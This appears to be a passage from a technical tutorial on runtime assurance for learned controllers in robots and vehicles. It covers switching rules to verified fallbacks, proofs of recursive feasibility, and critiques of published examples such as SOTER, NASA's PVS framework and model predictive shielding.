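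The progress measure is now the remaining length of the chosen route. It falls as the robot moves and drops by at least 0.3 m at each change of side, so a robot that starts with 6 m to go can change sides at most 20 times. The state must include the chosen side, and the proof must cover the changes of side as well as the motion between them. The robot may also spend some time on the longer route.

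## Proving the rule that switches control in both directions

Even with a sound fallback, the vehicle can hit the wall if the switching rule activates the fallback too late or returns control to the learned controller too early. A proof has to cover both decisions and whatever can happen between checks.

*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) gives a short list of conditions for proving a rule that switches control in both directions. SOTER is a programming framework for robots. The programmer pairs an unverified component with a fallback, and the compiler generates the switching rule.

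### SOTER's conditions

Let Δ be the decision period. While the learned controller acts, the rule computes at each check which states the system could reach within the next 2Δ under any allowed actions. If any of these states lies outside the safe set, the fallback takes over. While the fallback acts, the rule returns control to the learned controller at the first check when the state is in the safer set.

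| Condition | What the engineer must prove |
|---|---|
| Timing (P1a) | The rule runs every Δ, and each controller runs at least that often |
| Closure (P2a) | From every safe state, the fallback keeps the system in the safe set forever |
| Convergence (P2b) | From every safe state, the fallback brings the system into the safer set in finite time and keeps it there for at least Δ |
| Handback (P3) | From every state in the safer set, no allowed actions can take the system out of the safe set within 2Δ |

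The two controllers must also use the same outputs, so that either can replace the other.

The rule looks two periods ahead because up to Δ can pass before the next check, and up to another Δ before the fallback, which runs on its own schedule, issues its first command.

### The four cases of the proof

The proof is by induction over the checks and maintains two facts. Whenever the fallback is in control, the state is in the safe set. Whenever the learned controller is in control, the state will stay in the safe set for at least another Δ, whatever that controller does. Suppose both facts have held up to the present check.

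- **The fallback keeps control.** Closure keeps the state in the safe set.
- **The fallback gives control back.** The state is in the safer set, so the handback condition guarantees 2Δ of safety under any actions. The next check comes after Δ, when at least Δ of that guarantee is left.
- **The learned controller keeps control.** The rule has just confirmed 2Δ of safety, so again at least Δ is left at the next check.
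- **The learned controller loses control.** The previous check guaranteed 2Δ of safety, and Δ has passed. The fallback runs within the remaining Δ, while the state is still in the safe set, and closure covers everything after that.

No case uses convergence, and Desai and colleagues point out that their safety theorem doesn't need it. If convergence fails, the system stays safe but the learned controller may never act again. A reader can therefore accept the safety claim even if the convergence argument is missing or wrong.

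### Why "safe" has to mean recoverable

Closure fails if the safe set contains every state without a collision. At 20 m/s, the vehicle can travel at most 4.06 m in two periods of 0.1 s, so a rule using that set would let it come within about 4 m of the wall before switching to the fallback, and it would hit the wall at about 19 m/s even with the brakes fully on. SOTER's safe set has to be the fallback's recoverable set, which for this vehicle is d ≥ v²/10.

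The paper defines its safe sets loosely. It defines the drone's safe set as the region that no obstacle occupies, which cannot satisfy closure if the drone needs any distance to stop. It also calls any battery charge above zero safe, but its takeover test is stricter and correct, requiring the drone to land if its charge, minus the most it could use in 2Δ, is less than it needs to land from its maximum height.

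With the recoverable set, the calculation for the vehicle is short. If it accelerates at 3 m/s² for a time T, its slack, d − v²/10, falls by 1.6vT + 2.4T², so the fallback can still stop it afterwards if

d ≥ v²/10 + 1.6vT + 2.4T².

| Speed | Recoverable now | After one period of any action | After two periods | Safer set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 0 m | 0.024 m | 0.096 m | 1 m |
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 11.6 m | 13.3 m | 16 m |
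| 20 m/s | 40 m | 43.2 m | 46.5 m | 51 m |

One period is enough if the fallback's command takes effect at the check. SOTER allows for a late fallback, so it needs two periods. The last column shows the safer set defined earlier, d ≥ 1 + 0.5v + v²/10. It satisfies the handback condition because it requires a larger gap than the two-period column at every speed.

Checking less often increases the distance the two-period rule requires. With a decision period of 0.5 s instead of 0.1 s, the rule would require 74.4 m at 20 m/s.

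The delay in a real machine can also be much longer than its decision period. Jäger and colleagues tested a wheeled robot that had to stay within 1 m of its path and checked its state every 0.05 s. In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the proof, looking one period ahead was always enough. On the physical robot, with deliberate steering faults, looking one period ahead let the robot stray by as much as 11.4 m. Looking ten periods ahead still allowed three violations, and only fifteen kept every configuration within the limit. They found that number by trial, so it is not guaranteed to work for other paths or surfaces.

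### A vehicle that can never hand control back

The table also shows why convergence fails for a fallback that can only brake. A stationary vehicle needs a gap of at least 0.096 m to satisfy the handback condition. If it stops closer than that, it stays there and never meets the condition.

This can happen from high speed. A vehicle travelling at 20 m/s, 46.5 m from the wall, just passes the two-period check. If the learned controller then accelerates fully, the next check fails. If the fallback then starts a whole period late, the vehicle stops 4 mm from the wall.

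Taking over earlier only postpones the problem, because no action in this model raises the slack. A learned controller that keeps heading for the wall will eventually use up the slack, wherever the engineer puts the boundary. Unless the model includes a reverse gear, the engineer should claim convergence only from states with enough slack.

### SOTER's drone experiments

Desai and colleagues built a surveillance drone with three guarded modules, one each for route planning, low-level flight control and the battery. On a course past four points, the drone took 10 s on average with the unverified flight controller alone, but it could hit obstacles. It took 24 s with the fallback alone and 14 s with the guarded combination.

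They then simulated 104 hours of flight between random points, covering about 1,500 km. The unverified components were in control more than 96 per cent of the time. Fallbacks took control and avoided a possible failure 109 times, but the drone still crashed 34 times, about once every three hours.

In all 34 crashes, the switching rule called the fallback, but the computer did not run it in time. This violated the theorem's timing condition, so the theorem did not apply. The results are therefore stronger evidence for the switching logic than for the safety of the drone as a whole. Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system, which guarantees when each program runs, would prevent such crashes, but they left that for future work.

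### A machine-checked rule in differential dynamic logic

It is easy to overlook a case in a proof written in prose. At NASA, Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, proved a general switching rule in PVS, a theorem prover that accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules. They wrote the guarded system as a hybrid program:

((?M ; α) ∪ (?¬M ; β))*

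Here α is the system under the learned controller, β is the system under the fallback, and M is the condition under which the learned controller may act. The test ?M lets a run continue only if M is true. A semicolon means "then", ∪ means "or", and the star repeats the whole program any number of times. While α runs, the program tests M at least once every τ seconds.

Differential dynamic logic breaks a claim about such a program into claims about its parts:

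- [?M] P means M → P.
- [α ; β] P means [α] [β] P.
- [α ∪ β] P means [α] P ∧ [β] P.
- To prove [α*] P, find a condition that is true at the start, stays true through each run of α, and implies P.

The engineer can either solve a differential equation or show from its derivatives that P cannot become false. The rest of the proof is ordinary arithmetic.

The NASA rule packages these steps for guarded controllers. To prove that a safety condition S always holds, the engineer chooses a handover condition G and proves three subgoals:

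1. At the start, S is true, and so is M or G.
2. From any state in S, every monitored run of α ends with S true and with M or G true.
3. From any state in G, the fallback keeps S true however many times it runs.

For the vehicle with τ = 0.1 s, let S and G both be d > v²/10, and let M be d > v²/10 + 0.16v + 0.024. At 30 m and 10 m/s the first subgoal is true, since M requires 11.6 m. For the second, each stretch of α starts with M true and lasts at most 0.1 s. The slack, d − v²/10, falls fastest when the vehicle accelerates at 3 m/s², and the extra 0.16v + 0.024 in M is exactly the most it can lose in that time. For the third, full braking keeps the slack constant.

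S could not have been d > 0 here either. A run may end before anything has moved, so the second subgoal implies that every state in S satisfies M or G. A vehicle 1 m from the wall at 20 m/s satisfies d > 0, but if it also satisfied M or G, one of the subgoals would fail.

### What machine checking adds

The NASA team proved the general rule once, with the learned controller left unspecified, so a user needs to prove only the three subgoals. The prover also exposes missing assumptions. Slagel and colleagues discovered the longest permissible time between checks in their braking example while trying to complete the proof.

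A prover checks only the formulas in its files, which may differ from the printed ones. The constants in the paper's braking example do not work. Suppose the vehicle starts from rest with 1 m of room and can accelerate or brake at 4 m/s². The printed formulas then allow 0.5 s between checks. After 0.5 s of full acceleration, the vehicle has moved 0.5 m and reached 2 m/s, which still satisfies the printed M. If it keeps accelerating until the next check, it will have moved 2 m, which is 1 m more than the room it had.

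*A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, by Slagel, White and colleagues, applies the method to unmanned aircraft and has a similar problem. In one example, a drone follows another and must not get too close. If the follower can be up to 10 m/s faster than the leader and brakes at 5 m/s², the printed condition reserves 10 m when the checks are continuous but only 7.5 m when they are a second apart. Less frequent checks should require a larger gap, and with checks a second apart the follower could close 20 m. Anyone reusing such a result should read the formulas in the proof files and try a few numbers.

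### Proving that handback is safe

The first NASA rule does not limit how long the fallback may run. The second paper adds a condition N for keeping the fallback in control and a fourth subgoal, which is to prove that M is true whenever N is false. The fallback therefore loses control only in states where the learned controller may act.

A separate theorem in that paper shows that the system can regain M after losing it. Because the theorem uses the "some run" operator, it doesn't establish that the system always does so, which SOTER's convergence condition requires.

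One of the paper's examples is a fixed-wing aircraft that cannot stop and must stay inside a circular airspace. The learned controller may fly in an inner circle. Outside that circle, the fallback turns the aircraft until it faces the centre, then flies straight in. The ring between the two circles must be as wide as the distance flown between checks plus twice the largest turning radius. At 30 m/s, with a check every second and a turning radius of 100 m, that is 230 m.

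It is tempting to treat handback as a matter of performance only. Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, do this for a neural network that controls voltage in a small power grid. Their takeover test predicts a barrier function h one period ahead and subtracts a bound on the prediction error. Their handback condition is

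h ≥ mη|dh/dt|,

where η is the decision period and m is more than 1. At its present rate of change, h would then take at least m periods to reach zero. They call the condition heuristic and argue that it does not affect safety.

That argument fails for the stated decision logic because the logic does not run the takeover test on the learned controller's first action after a handback. For the braking vehicle, let h be the slack. Under braking, h is constant, so dh/dt is zero and the handback condition is true immediately, whatever the value of m.

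| Time (s) | Gap (m) | Speed (m/s) | Slack (m) | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 20 | 5 | Passes the takeover test and accelerates |
| 0.1 | 42.985 | 20.3 | 1.776 | Fails the test, so the fallback brakes |
| 0.2 | 40.98 | 19.8 | 1.776 | Handback, and the vehicle accelerates |
| 0.3 | 38.985 | 20.1 | −1.416 | Can no longer stop in time |

Testing the first action as well would prevent this, and so would SOTER's handback condition. Damare and colleagues also mention a stricter condition that uses the largest possible rate of change instead of the current one. It rules out another takeover for m periods, but they preferred the heuristic because the stricter condition might keep the fallback in control longer than necessary.

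### Chattering and hysteresis

A safe handback can still come too early to be useful. Suppose the vehicle starts at 46.5 m and 20 m/s, its learned controller accelerates whenever it can, and the fallback acts immediately. If the rule uses the two-period test in both directions, the fallback takes over nine times in 5.5 s. After each handback, the learned controller runs for only one period before the fallback takes over again. The vehicle stops 7.6 cm from the wall.

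The usual remedy for such chattering is hysteresis, a stricter condition for handback than for takeover. If the same vehicle must be in the safer set before handback, the fallback takes over only twice. It brakes for 3.2 s the first time, and the learned controller then runs for three periods. After the second takeover, the vehicle stops 99.6 cm from the wall, just short of the metre it needs to resume.

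The NASA aircraft example uses the same inner circle for takeover and handback, so it has no hysteresis. The aircraft stays in its airspace, but a bad learned controller could make it cross that circle repeatedly.

The effect of hysteresis depends on how far apart the fallback's recoverable set and the handback set already are. Jäger and colleagues return control when a Lyapunov function V falls below a fraction of its limit. They tried fractions of 0.8, 0.9 and 1 in simulation and found no systematic effect, probably because the recoverable set was already much larger than the handback set.

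### Dwell time

Another remedy is a minimum dwell time, which keeps a controller in charge for a set period after each switch. Keeping the fallback in charge longer is always safe, because closure holds indefinitely. Keeping the learned controller in charge is safe only for the period that the handback condition covers. Suspending the takeover test for a second to avoid chattering would invalidate the proof if that period is shorter than a second.

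Dwell time also matters because two stable controllers can be unstable together. Suppose the state is a pair of errors (x, y) that should both be zero. Controller A changes (x, y) to (2y, 0), and controller B changes it to (0, 2x). Either one alone removes any error in two steps. If they alternate, starting with B, the state goes from (1, 0) to (0, 2), (4, 0), (0, 8) and so on, doubling at every step. If each controller has to act for at least two steps at a time, the error vanishes.

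However, switching more slowly can sometimes make a system unstable. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Discrete-Time Switched Linear Systems* (2021) examines a pair of stable systems that remains stable under any switching with at least 15 steps between switches. With regular switching, the state diverges if the interval is 6, 7, 8 or 14 steps but converges for every other interval from 1 to 15. Testing only intervals of 5, 10 and 13 steps would therefore miss the instability.

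A fixed minimum dwell time can be needlessly strict when a system occasionally has to switch twice in quick succession. *A general stability criterion for switched linear systems* (2009) describes an alternative, average dwell time, which it credits to Morse and Hespanha. Individual intervals between switches may be short as long as the average is long enough. However, *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (2024) gives an example of a system that is stable under a minimum dwell time but whose state grows without limit when the same value is required only as an average.

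No dwell time is necessary if the same Lyapunov function decreases under both controllers, because every step then lowers it, whichever controller acts. Jäger and colleagues use this argument to justify handing control back without a dwell time. The argument doesn't cover an unverified network, which may well raise the function. Their robot's safety depends on the takeover test instead.

In a guarded system that satisfies closure, timing and handback, the state cannot leave the safe set, even if the two controllers are unstable together. The instability would show up as endless takeovers, which are bad for the machine but do not violate the safety condition.

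### Guarding an uncertified linear controller

The performance lost to a guard of this kind can be calculated for linear systems with random noise. Lu and Mo (2022), in *Ensuring the Safety of Uncertified Linear State-Feedback Controllers via Switching*, consider x⁺ = Ax + Bu + w, with Gaussian noise w. The learned controller sets u = K₁x and may be unstable, while the fallback sets u = K₀x and is known to be stable. When the size of the state reaches a threshold M, the fallback takes over for t steps.

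They measure performance by the long-run average of a quadratic cost, which increases with the size of the state and of the control action. With an unstable controller and no guard, this average is infinite. With the guard it is finite for any K₁. To see why, let V be a quadratic Lyapunov function that the fallback multiplies by at most ρ < 1 per step, apart from noise. The learned controller acts only when the state is smaller than M, so one step from there cannot raise V above some number C, again apart from noise. In both cases

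E[V(x⁺)] ≤ ρV(x) + C + W,

where W is the average contribution of the noise. If the state starts at zero, the expected value of V can therefore never exceed (C + W)/(1 − ρ).

That bound does not depend on the dwell time t, but t affects how the system behaves. In a two-dimensional example with M = 10, the learned controller had learned an unstable setting from noisy data. With t = 1, the state oscillated around the threshold. With t = 30, the fallback took over once, and the learned controller improved in the meantime.

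If the learned controller is in fact stable, the guard only gets in the way. For large enough M and t, Lu and Mo prove that the extra cost is at most of order

t^(1/4) · e^(−cM²),

where c depends on the system. Doubling the threshold quadruples the exponent, so a generous threshold makes unnecessary takeovers very rare. They also simulated a simplified chemical plant with eight state variables, raising M and t slowly as the controller learned. The cost stayed finite while the early controllers were unstable, and the extra cost later shrank towards zero.

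C grows with the strength of the learned controller, so the bound can be finite but very large. A companion paper, *Safe and Efficient Switching Controller Design for Partially Observed Linear-Gaussian Systems* (Lu and Mo, 2022), avoids this with a different test. It assumes sensors do not reveal the whole state, so the guard compares the two controllers' proposed actions and switches to the fallback if they differ by M or more. The learned controller then acts as a disturbance of size less than M on the fallback, and the bound on the cost does not depend on the learned controller.

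Neither result proves safety in the sense of G (d > 0). Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so the state will eventually cross any boundary, and a bounded average does not determine how often this happens. The chemical plant was also an easy case. It is stable without control, so the fallback in both papers' simulations of it was to do nothing.

### Several guarded modules in one machine

A robot usually has to meet more than one safety condition. Desai and colleagues prove that if each module satisfies its own conditions, and no two modules share a controller or an output, then all their safety conditions hold together. This follows because each module's proof already allows for any behaviour by the rest of the machine, including the other modules.

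The requirement of separate outputs is hard to meet when the responses to several dangers must control the same wheels. In *SOTER on ROS*, Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues (2020) simulated two delivery robots, each with three monitors. If a collision threatened, one robot waited for the other. If a robot was about to leave its permitted area, it skipped to the next destination, and if its battery was low, it drove to the charger. More than one monitor can raise an alarm at once, so the programmers ranked them, with collisions first, the boundary second and the battery last.

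Ranking the fallbacks determines which one acts, but it doesn't keep the proofs for the others valid. For example, a robot that waits for its neighbour uses charge that the battery module had reserved for the trip to the charger. Shivakumar and colleagues write that combining the monitors' decisions is still a manual step. Desai and colleagues also warn that one module's fallback may be safe only if another module switches to its fallback too.

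Sometimes no ranking of the modules works. Suppose the vehicle has to brake at 5 m/s² to avoid the wall, but at no more than 3 m/s² to avoid being hit by the car behind. Whichever module takes priority, the other's guarantee no longer holds. The engineer needs a single fallback that satisfies both conditions, in this case one that brakes at 3 m/s². Its recoverable set is d ≥ v²/6, so at 20 m/s it has to start braking at least 66.7 m from the wall instead of 40 m.

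## Checking at run time that the fallback can still recover

The switching rules in the previous section compare the state with a recoverable set that engineers computed before deployment. Computing that set is impractical if the state has too many variables or if obstacles appear unexpectedly. The switching rule can instead simulate the fallback, starting from the state that the learned controller's proposed action would produce.

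Suppose the braking vehicle is 43 m from the wall at 20 m/s, and the learned controller proposes an acceleration of 1 m/s². The model predicts that one decision period later the vehicle will be 40.995 m from the wall, moving at 20.1 m/s. In simulation, the fallback stops the vehicle from that state 0.59 m from the wall, so the rule accepts the proposal. It would reject an acceleration of 3 m/s², because the vehicle would then be 40.985 m away and need 41.2 m to stop. A rule based on the worst possible proposal requires 43.2 m at this speed, so it would have triggered the fallback in both cases.

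### The algorithm and its proof

The version below stores a plan, which is a list of actions that ends with one the system can repeat forever.

```
plan ← a verified plan for the starting state
at every check:
    x ← current state
    a ← action proposed by the learned controller
    candidate ← a, then the fallback's actions from the predicted next state
    if VERIFY(x, candidate) returns true before the deadline:
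        plan ← candidate
    apply the first action in plan
    delete that action from plan, unless it is the only one left

VERIFY(x, candidate):
    simulate candidate from x in the model
    return true if every state on the way is safe
        and the last state is in the terminal set
    otherwise return false
```

The terminal set contains only safe states, and once the system is in the set, repeating the plan's last action keeps it there. For the vehicle, the set contains every state in which the vehicle is stopped short of the wall, and the last action is to keep the brakes on. Such a set is usually much easier to find than the full recoverable set.

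Induction over the checks shows that the stored plan is always safe to follow from the current state. The initial plan is safe by assumption. At each check, the rule replaces the plan only with one that VERIFY has accepted, so the plan is still safe. The system then applies the plan's first action. If the model is correct, this leads to the next state of the simulated run, from which the rest of the plan is safe. If only one action is left, the system is in the terminal set, and repeating the action keeps it there. Either way, a safe plan exists at the next check. Control engineers call this property recursive feasibility.

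*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) gives a version of this proof that doesn't need a stored plan. If the check fails, the fallback policy acts from the current state. In a deterministic model, it takes the same actions that the rule simulated one step earlier, so the result is the same.

With disturbances, VERIFY has to track every state the system might reach and accept the plan only if all of them are safe. The simulation must also cover the time between steps. At 20 m/s the vehicle travels 2 m per period, so a program that tests only the end of each period could miss a post half a metre wide. Maderbacher and colleagues avoid this by adding to the model a failure state that the system can never leave, so a violation between two steps still shows up at the next step.

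### Fallbacks that nobody has verified

The proof doesn't assume that the fallback works. If the fallback produces a bad plan, VERIFY rejects it, so the fallback can be a neural network or any other program.

Bastani's fallback has two parts. A neural network is trained by trial and error to bring the robot close to a resting point, and a simple linear controller then holds it there. In the experiment, a cart had to move to the right while balancing a pole. In runs of 200 steps, the length used in training, the learned controller was safe even without a shield, and the shield only slowed it down. In runs of 1,000 steps, almost none of the states the unshielded controller visited were safe, while the shielded one stayed safe throughout. With the shield but no recovery network, the cart was also safe but hardly moved, because the rule kept it in the small region around a resting point.

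Storing the plan matters more when the fallback may find a safe plan at one check and fail to find one at the next. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, simulated seven robots crossing a circle to the opposite side. Both controllers planned by numerical optimization, which the team cut short to make the controllers unreliable. At step 11 the fallback proposed a plan in which two robots' paths crossed. The rule rejected it, and the robots followed the stored plan to safety. In a test with 12 robots, the rule rejected ten proposals, yet every robot reached its target. The smallest separation between robots was 1.724 units, just above the required 1.7.

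The team also simulated F-16s flying toward each other across a circle. The fallback was a set of neural networks that approximate ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu was designed mainly for encounters between two aircraft. The run-time check required the aircraft to stay at least 1,500 feet apart.

| Aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with the run-time check |
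|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but caused much larger detours than necessary. The check let the aircraft fly almost straight because it intervened only when no verified plan began with the proposed action.

### Mistakes in the terminal set

The terminal set is the only part of the check that covers the time after the plan ends, and mistakes in it are easy to miss. In the robot experiment, every plan ends with zero acceleration, so the robots continue in straight lines. Mehmood and colleagues accept a plan if these lines do not cross, and write that the robots then cannot collide. But they define a collision as a separation of less than 1.7 units, so two robots approaching each other on parallel lines half a unit apart would pass the test and still collide. A correct test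 would check that no two robots are getting closer in the final state, because at constant velocity they would then never get closer. The team uses this kind of test for aircraft.

Bastani's terminal set has a different gap. The cart can rest at any position, and the linear controller is safe in a different region for each resting point. The controller always steers toward the nearest resting point. The proof assumes that a state in any of these regions is also in the nearest resting point's region, but this need not be true. The controller could avoid the problem by storing which resting point it was steering toward. Bastani also computed the regions from a polynomial approximation of the cart's motion and acknowledges that the guarantee doesn't strictly hold with such an approximation.

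A terminal set can also be correct but too small to be useful. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, tested a simulated one-legged robot meant to hop forward. The terminal set was so small that the fallback acted at every step, and all of the robot's reward came from staying upright. They estimated this set from 256 simulated runs per candidate size, which is evidence that the set is correct, but not a proof.

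### Computing deadlines

If VERIFY has not finished by the deadline, the rule treats the plan as rejected. In the example at the start of this section, the stored plan is to accelerate at 1 m/s² for one period and then brake. If the next check hangs, the vehicle brakes, and if every later check also hangs, it stops 0.59 m from the wall. If a later check finishes in time and accepts a proposal, the learned controller resumes. A slow check therefore reduces performance but not safety. Mehmood and colleagues apply the same deadline to both controllers, so an infinite loop in either does no harm as long as it cannot block the rule.

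As in SOTER, some code still has to run on time, but here it is only the few instructions that read the next action from memory and send it to the brakes.

The pseudocode also does not account for the time a successful check takes. If verification takes 80 ms, the vehicle has moved 1.6 m since the measurement, which is more than its 0.59 m margin. Verification should therefore start early. While the vehicle carries out one action, the rule can verify a plan that starts from the state the model predicts for the end of the period.

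A short limit on the simulation's length makes the rule more cautious but never unsafe. Braking from 20.1 m/s takes 41 periods, so a rule that simulates at most 30 periods would reject every plan that involves braking from more than 15 m/s.

Mehmood and colleagues checked the seven robots in about 2 ms on a laptop, even with disturbances and 28 quantities in the state. Checking the aircraft took more computation. The simulator ran 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, so one processor core could simulate only about 7 s of flight for 15 aircraft in each two-second decision period, while crossing the circle takes nearly two minutes. The experiment shows that the logic works, but a real-time version would probably need faster code or more processors.

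### Keeping proofs for later use

The algorithm above discards each verification result once the plan is out of date, so it may prove nearly the same thing thousands of times. *Provable Correct and Adaptive Simplex Architecture for Bounded-Liveness Properties* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that keeps the results. The program starts with a small recoverable set computed in advance. If a proposed action would lead outside the set, the program takes a box around the predicted state and computes where the fallback would go from there. If every run safely returns to the known set, or stays in a new set that the fallback never leaves, the program adds the states to the recoverable set. If it cannot show this within a fixed number of steps, it treats the box as unsafe.

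In tests on a simulated racing car, computing the initial set took about 20 minutes on a desktop computer. Testing whether a state was in the set took about 10 ms, and proving a new region took less than a second. After the early laps, the car needed only about 40 new proofs per lap, or roughly one for every 50 checks. Larger boxes cover more states but are harder to prove safe. In one test without an initial set, making the boxes four times as wide reduced successful proofs from 2,945 to 803 but increased fallback interventions from 123 to 268.

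In this method, a proof finished too late for the current action is still useful because it applies whenever the car returns to the states it covers. The computer can therefore work on the proof while the fallback drives.

The 2025 version also repairs the fallback. If the fallback is unsafe from some state, the program searches for a short sequence of actions that leads back into the known set. It then verifies the sequence and adds it to the fallback. Ten simulated laps with repair took 4 hours on one track and 18 on another, so Maderbacher and colleagues recommend doing the repairs in a simulator before deployment. The proofs apply to a simplified car that changes speed instantly and can point in only 36 directions. A real car's heading could be up to 5 degrees off the nearest of these, and at 5 degrees the car would drift about 9 cm sideways from its predicted path for every metre travelled.

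### Adding up the risks of many checks

If the model is uncertain, VERIFY may only be able to show that recovery is very likely. Goodall and Belardinelli fit a Gaussian process to data instead of assuming that the equations of motion are known. A Gaussian process gives each prediction a variance, which is larger where there is less data. The program predicts an ellipsoid of likely states for each step of the recovery. It accepts the learned controller's action if all the ellipsoids are safe and the last one lies inside the terminal set.

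Each acceptance carries a small risk that the fallback would fail after all. If this risk is at most εₜ at step t, the probability of a failure over the whole run is at most

ε₀ + ε₁ + ε₂ + ...

The total risk is at most the sum of the risks at each step, even if the failures are not independent. A limit of 0.01 on the total risk over 1,000 steps therefore allows a risk of 0.01/1,000 = 0.00001 per step. With ten checks a second, a limit of one in a million per hour allows only about 3 in 100 billion per check.

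For a run with no fixed end, the risk allowed at each check has to shrink so that the sum stays finite. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest εₜ = ε/((t + 1)²π²). With ε = 0.01, this allows a risk of about one in a thousand at the first check but only one in a billion at the thousandth. Adding the risks can also greatly overstate the total. Supermartingales, random quantities whose expected value never rises, can sometimes give a tighter bound.

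The paper's figures need correcting. It gives the risk per step as 0.00001, but its total risks of 0.02 for 200 steps and 0.10 for 1,000 correspond to 0.0001. The ellipsoids are also too small. They should contain the state with a probability of at least 0.9999, but the paper sizes them using the normal distribution of a single quantity. The state has four quantities, so an ellipsoid of the default size contains it with a probability of only about 0.994. The proof also bounds the error at each recovery step separately, although the recovery fails if any step does. The steps must share the risk allowed per check, so with 20 recovery steps, a risk of 0.00001 per check leaves 0.0000005 for each step.

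The sum also leaves out the risk that the Gaussian process is wrong, which could make many checks fail together. The theorem accounts for this risk with a separate probability δ. It also assumes that the predicted states follow a normal distribution. Goodall and Belardinelli tested that assumption with 5,000 samples per step, and most of the later steps of the obstacle courses failed the test. Passing it would still give little evidence about events that happen once in 100,000 tries.

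In the experiments, the shielded controller violated the safety condition early in training, while the model was still poor. By the end, its measured safety probability was 1 in all ten test problems. On the task of moving a cart while balancing a pole, it scored 30.7, compared with 43.2 for Bastani's method, which had an exact model and no disturbances. A method that only limits the average number of violations scored 152, with a safety probability of 0.98.

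For the cart, checking a 20-step recovery took 1.7 s and checking a 100-step recovery took 6.5 s, which is far too slow for a pole that needs correcting many times a second. Estimating the risk from 5,000 random samples took even longer, at 36 s and 116 s respectively.

### Testing a learned measure of progress

The CALF wrapper, introduced in *A universal policy wrapper with guarantees* (Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues, 2025), uses no model at run time. It relies on the critic, a network trained alongside the learned controller to estimate future reward, and measures progress by the negative of the critic's value. If this measure falls at least ν below its previous lowest value, the learned controller acts. Otherwise the fallback usually acts, but the learned controller may still act with a probability that shrinks over time.

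The proof doesn't require the critic to be accurate, but the critic's value must have an upper limit. Each new record exceeds the last by at least ν, so there can be only finitely many records. The probabilities of the extra turns have a finite sum, so the number of extra turns is also finite with probability 1. After some point only the fallback acts, and it takes the system to the goal.

This proves convergence but not closure, since the test doesn't keep the system out of unsafe states on the way to the goal. The proof also assumes that the fallback can reach the goal from every state. A vehicle that has hit the wall cannot reach it, so the theorem doesn't apply to systems that can fail irreversibly. A second theorem bounds how far the system strays from the goal, but the bound depends on the critic and the system's largest possible step, so the region it allows may be much larger than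 the safe set.

Bolychev and colleagues tested the wrapper on a pendulum and on a cart that had to swing up a pole. With no extra turns for the learned controller, the system reached the goal in all 30 trials of every experiment. With extra turns, it sometimes failed when the learned controller was only partly trained. They attribute these failures to runs that were too short for the guarantee to take effect. The settings support this explanation, because in the most permissive mode the probability of an extra turn starts at 95 per cent and is still 86 per cent after 1,000 steps, the length of the longest trials.

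### When to compute the set in advance

The table summarizes what each method assumes and what it can guarantee if those assumptions hold.

| Method | Model | Terminal set | Work at each check | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani | Known and deterministic, with known obstacles | Invariant under the fallback, proved in advance | Simulate the fallback for a limited number of steps | Safe forever |
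| Mehmood and colleagues | Known, with bounded disturbances | States where repeating the last action is safe | Simulate the plan, or compute all states it might reach | Safe forever |
| Maderbacher and colleagues | Known hybrid system | A recoverable set that grows during use | Look up the state, and sometimes prove a new region | Safe forever, including deadlines |
| Goodall and Belardinelli | Learned from data | Given in advance with a linear fallback | Predict an ellipsoid for each recovery step | Safe with a stated probability |
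| Bolychev and colleagues | None at run time | None, but the fallback must reach the goal from every state | Evaluate the critic | Reaches the goal eventually |

A set computed in advance is better when the state has few variables and the surroundings don't change. For the braking vehicle, comparing d with v²/10 takes almost no time, while simulating the fallback can take 41 steps. Reviewers can also examine the set before deployment to see where the fallback will take over. With a run-time check, they may not know how often the fallback will fail to find a plan, and a machine whose fallback rarely finds one will be safe but won't do useful work.

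Run-time checks suit robots that meet new obstacles and systems with many interacting parts better than sets computed in advance do. The 15 aircraft have 240 quantities in their combined state, far too many for a grid. Engineers can combine the two approaches by using a set computed in advance as the terminal set. This shortens the simulation, because the fallback only has to reach that set. If the terminal set is the whole recoverable set, the simulation needs only one step, and the check becomes the one-period test from the previous section.

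## Verifying a fallback or certificate that is a neural network

The braking fallback is a one-line rule, and its stopping distance can be checked by hand. Nobody has an equally simple rule for steadying a tumbling quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. The classical approach approximates the equations of motion near hovering with linear ones and computes the best controller for those, called a linear quadratic regulator. Its proof usually covers only states close to hovering, so the switching rule has to switch to it early. A neural network trained as a fallback may recover from many more states.

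The run-time checks in the previous section let engineers use a neural-network fallback without verifying it, but the switching rule then has to simulate the network at every check. If engineers prove in advance that the network works, the rule only has to compare one number with a threshold. They can train a network to serve as the fallback, its certificate, or both. The inequalities to prove are the same as for a hand-written controller, and the proof doesn't depend on how the training went because it concerns only the finished weights. The proof is difficult because the inequalities now contain a function with hundreds or thousands of weights and must hold at every point of a continuous region.

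Testing is a poor substitute for such a proof. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained more than 250 networks to steer a particle past obstacles and examined five of the best. None of the five collided in 100 random trials, but for each one a verifier found inputs that made it behave unsafely. A network that collides in 0.3 per cent of trials has about a three in four chance of completing 100 trials without a collision.

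### The train-and-verify loop

Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, train a controller and a Lyapunov function V together. Their two test systems are a pendulum that should balance upright and a vehicle that should follow a circular path. They first train the controller to imitate a linear quadratic regulator, then train V to fall under that controller. After this preparation they train both networks in a loop:

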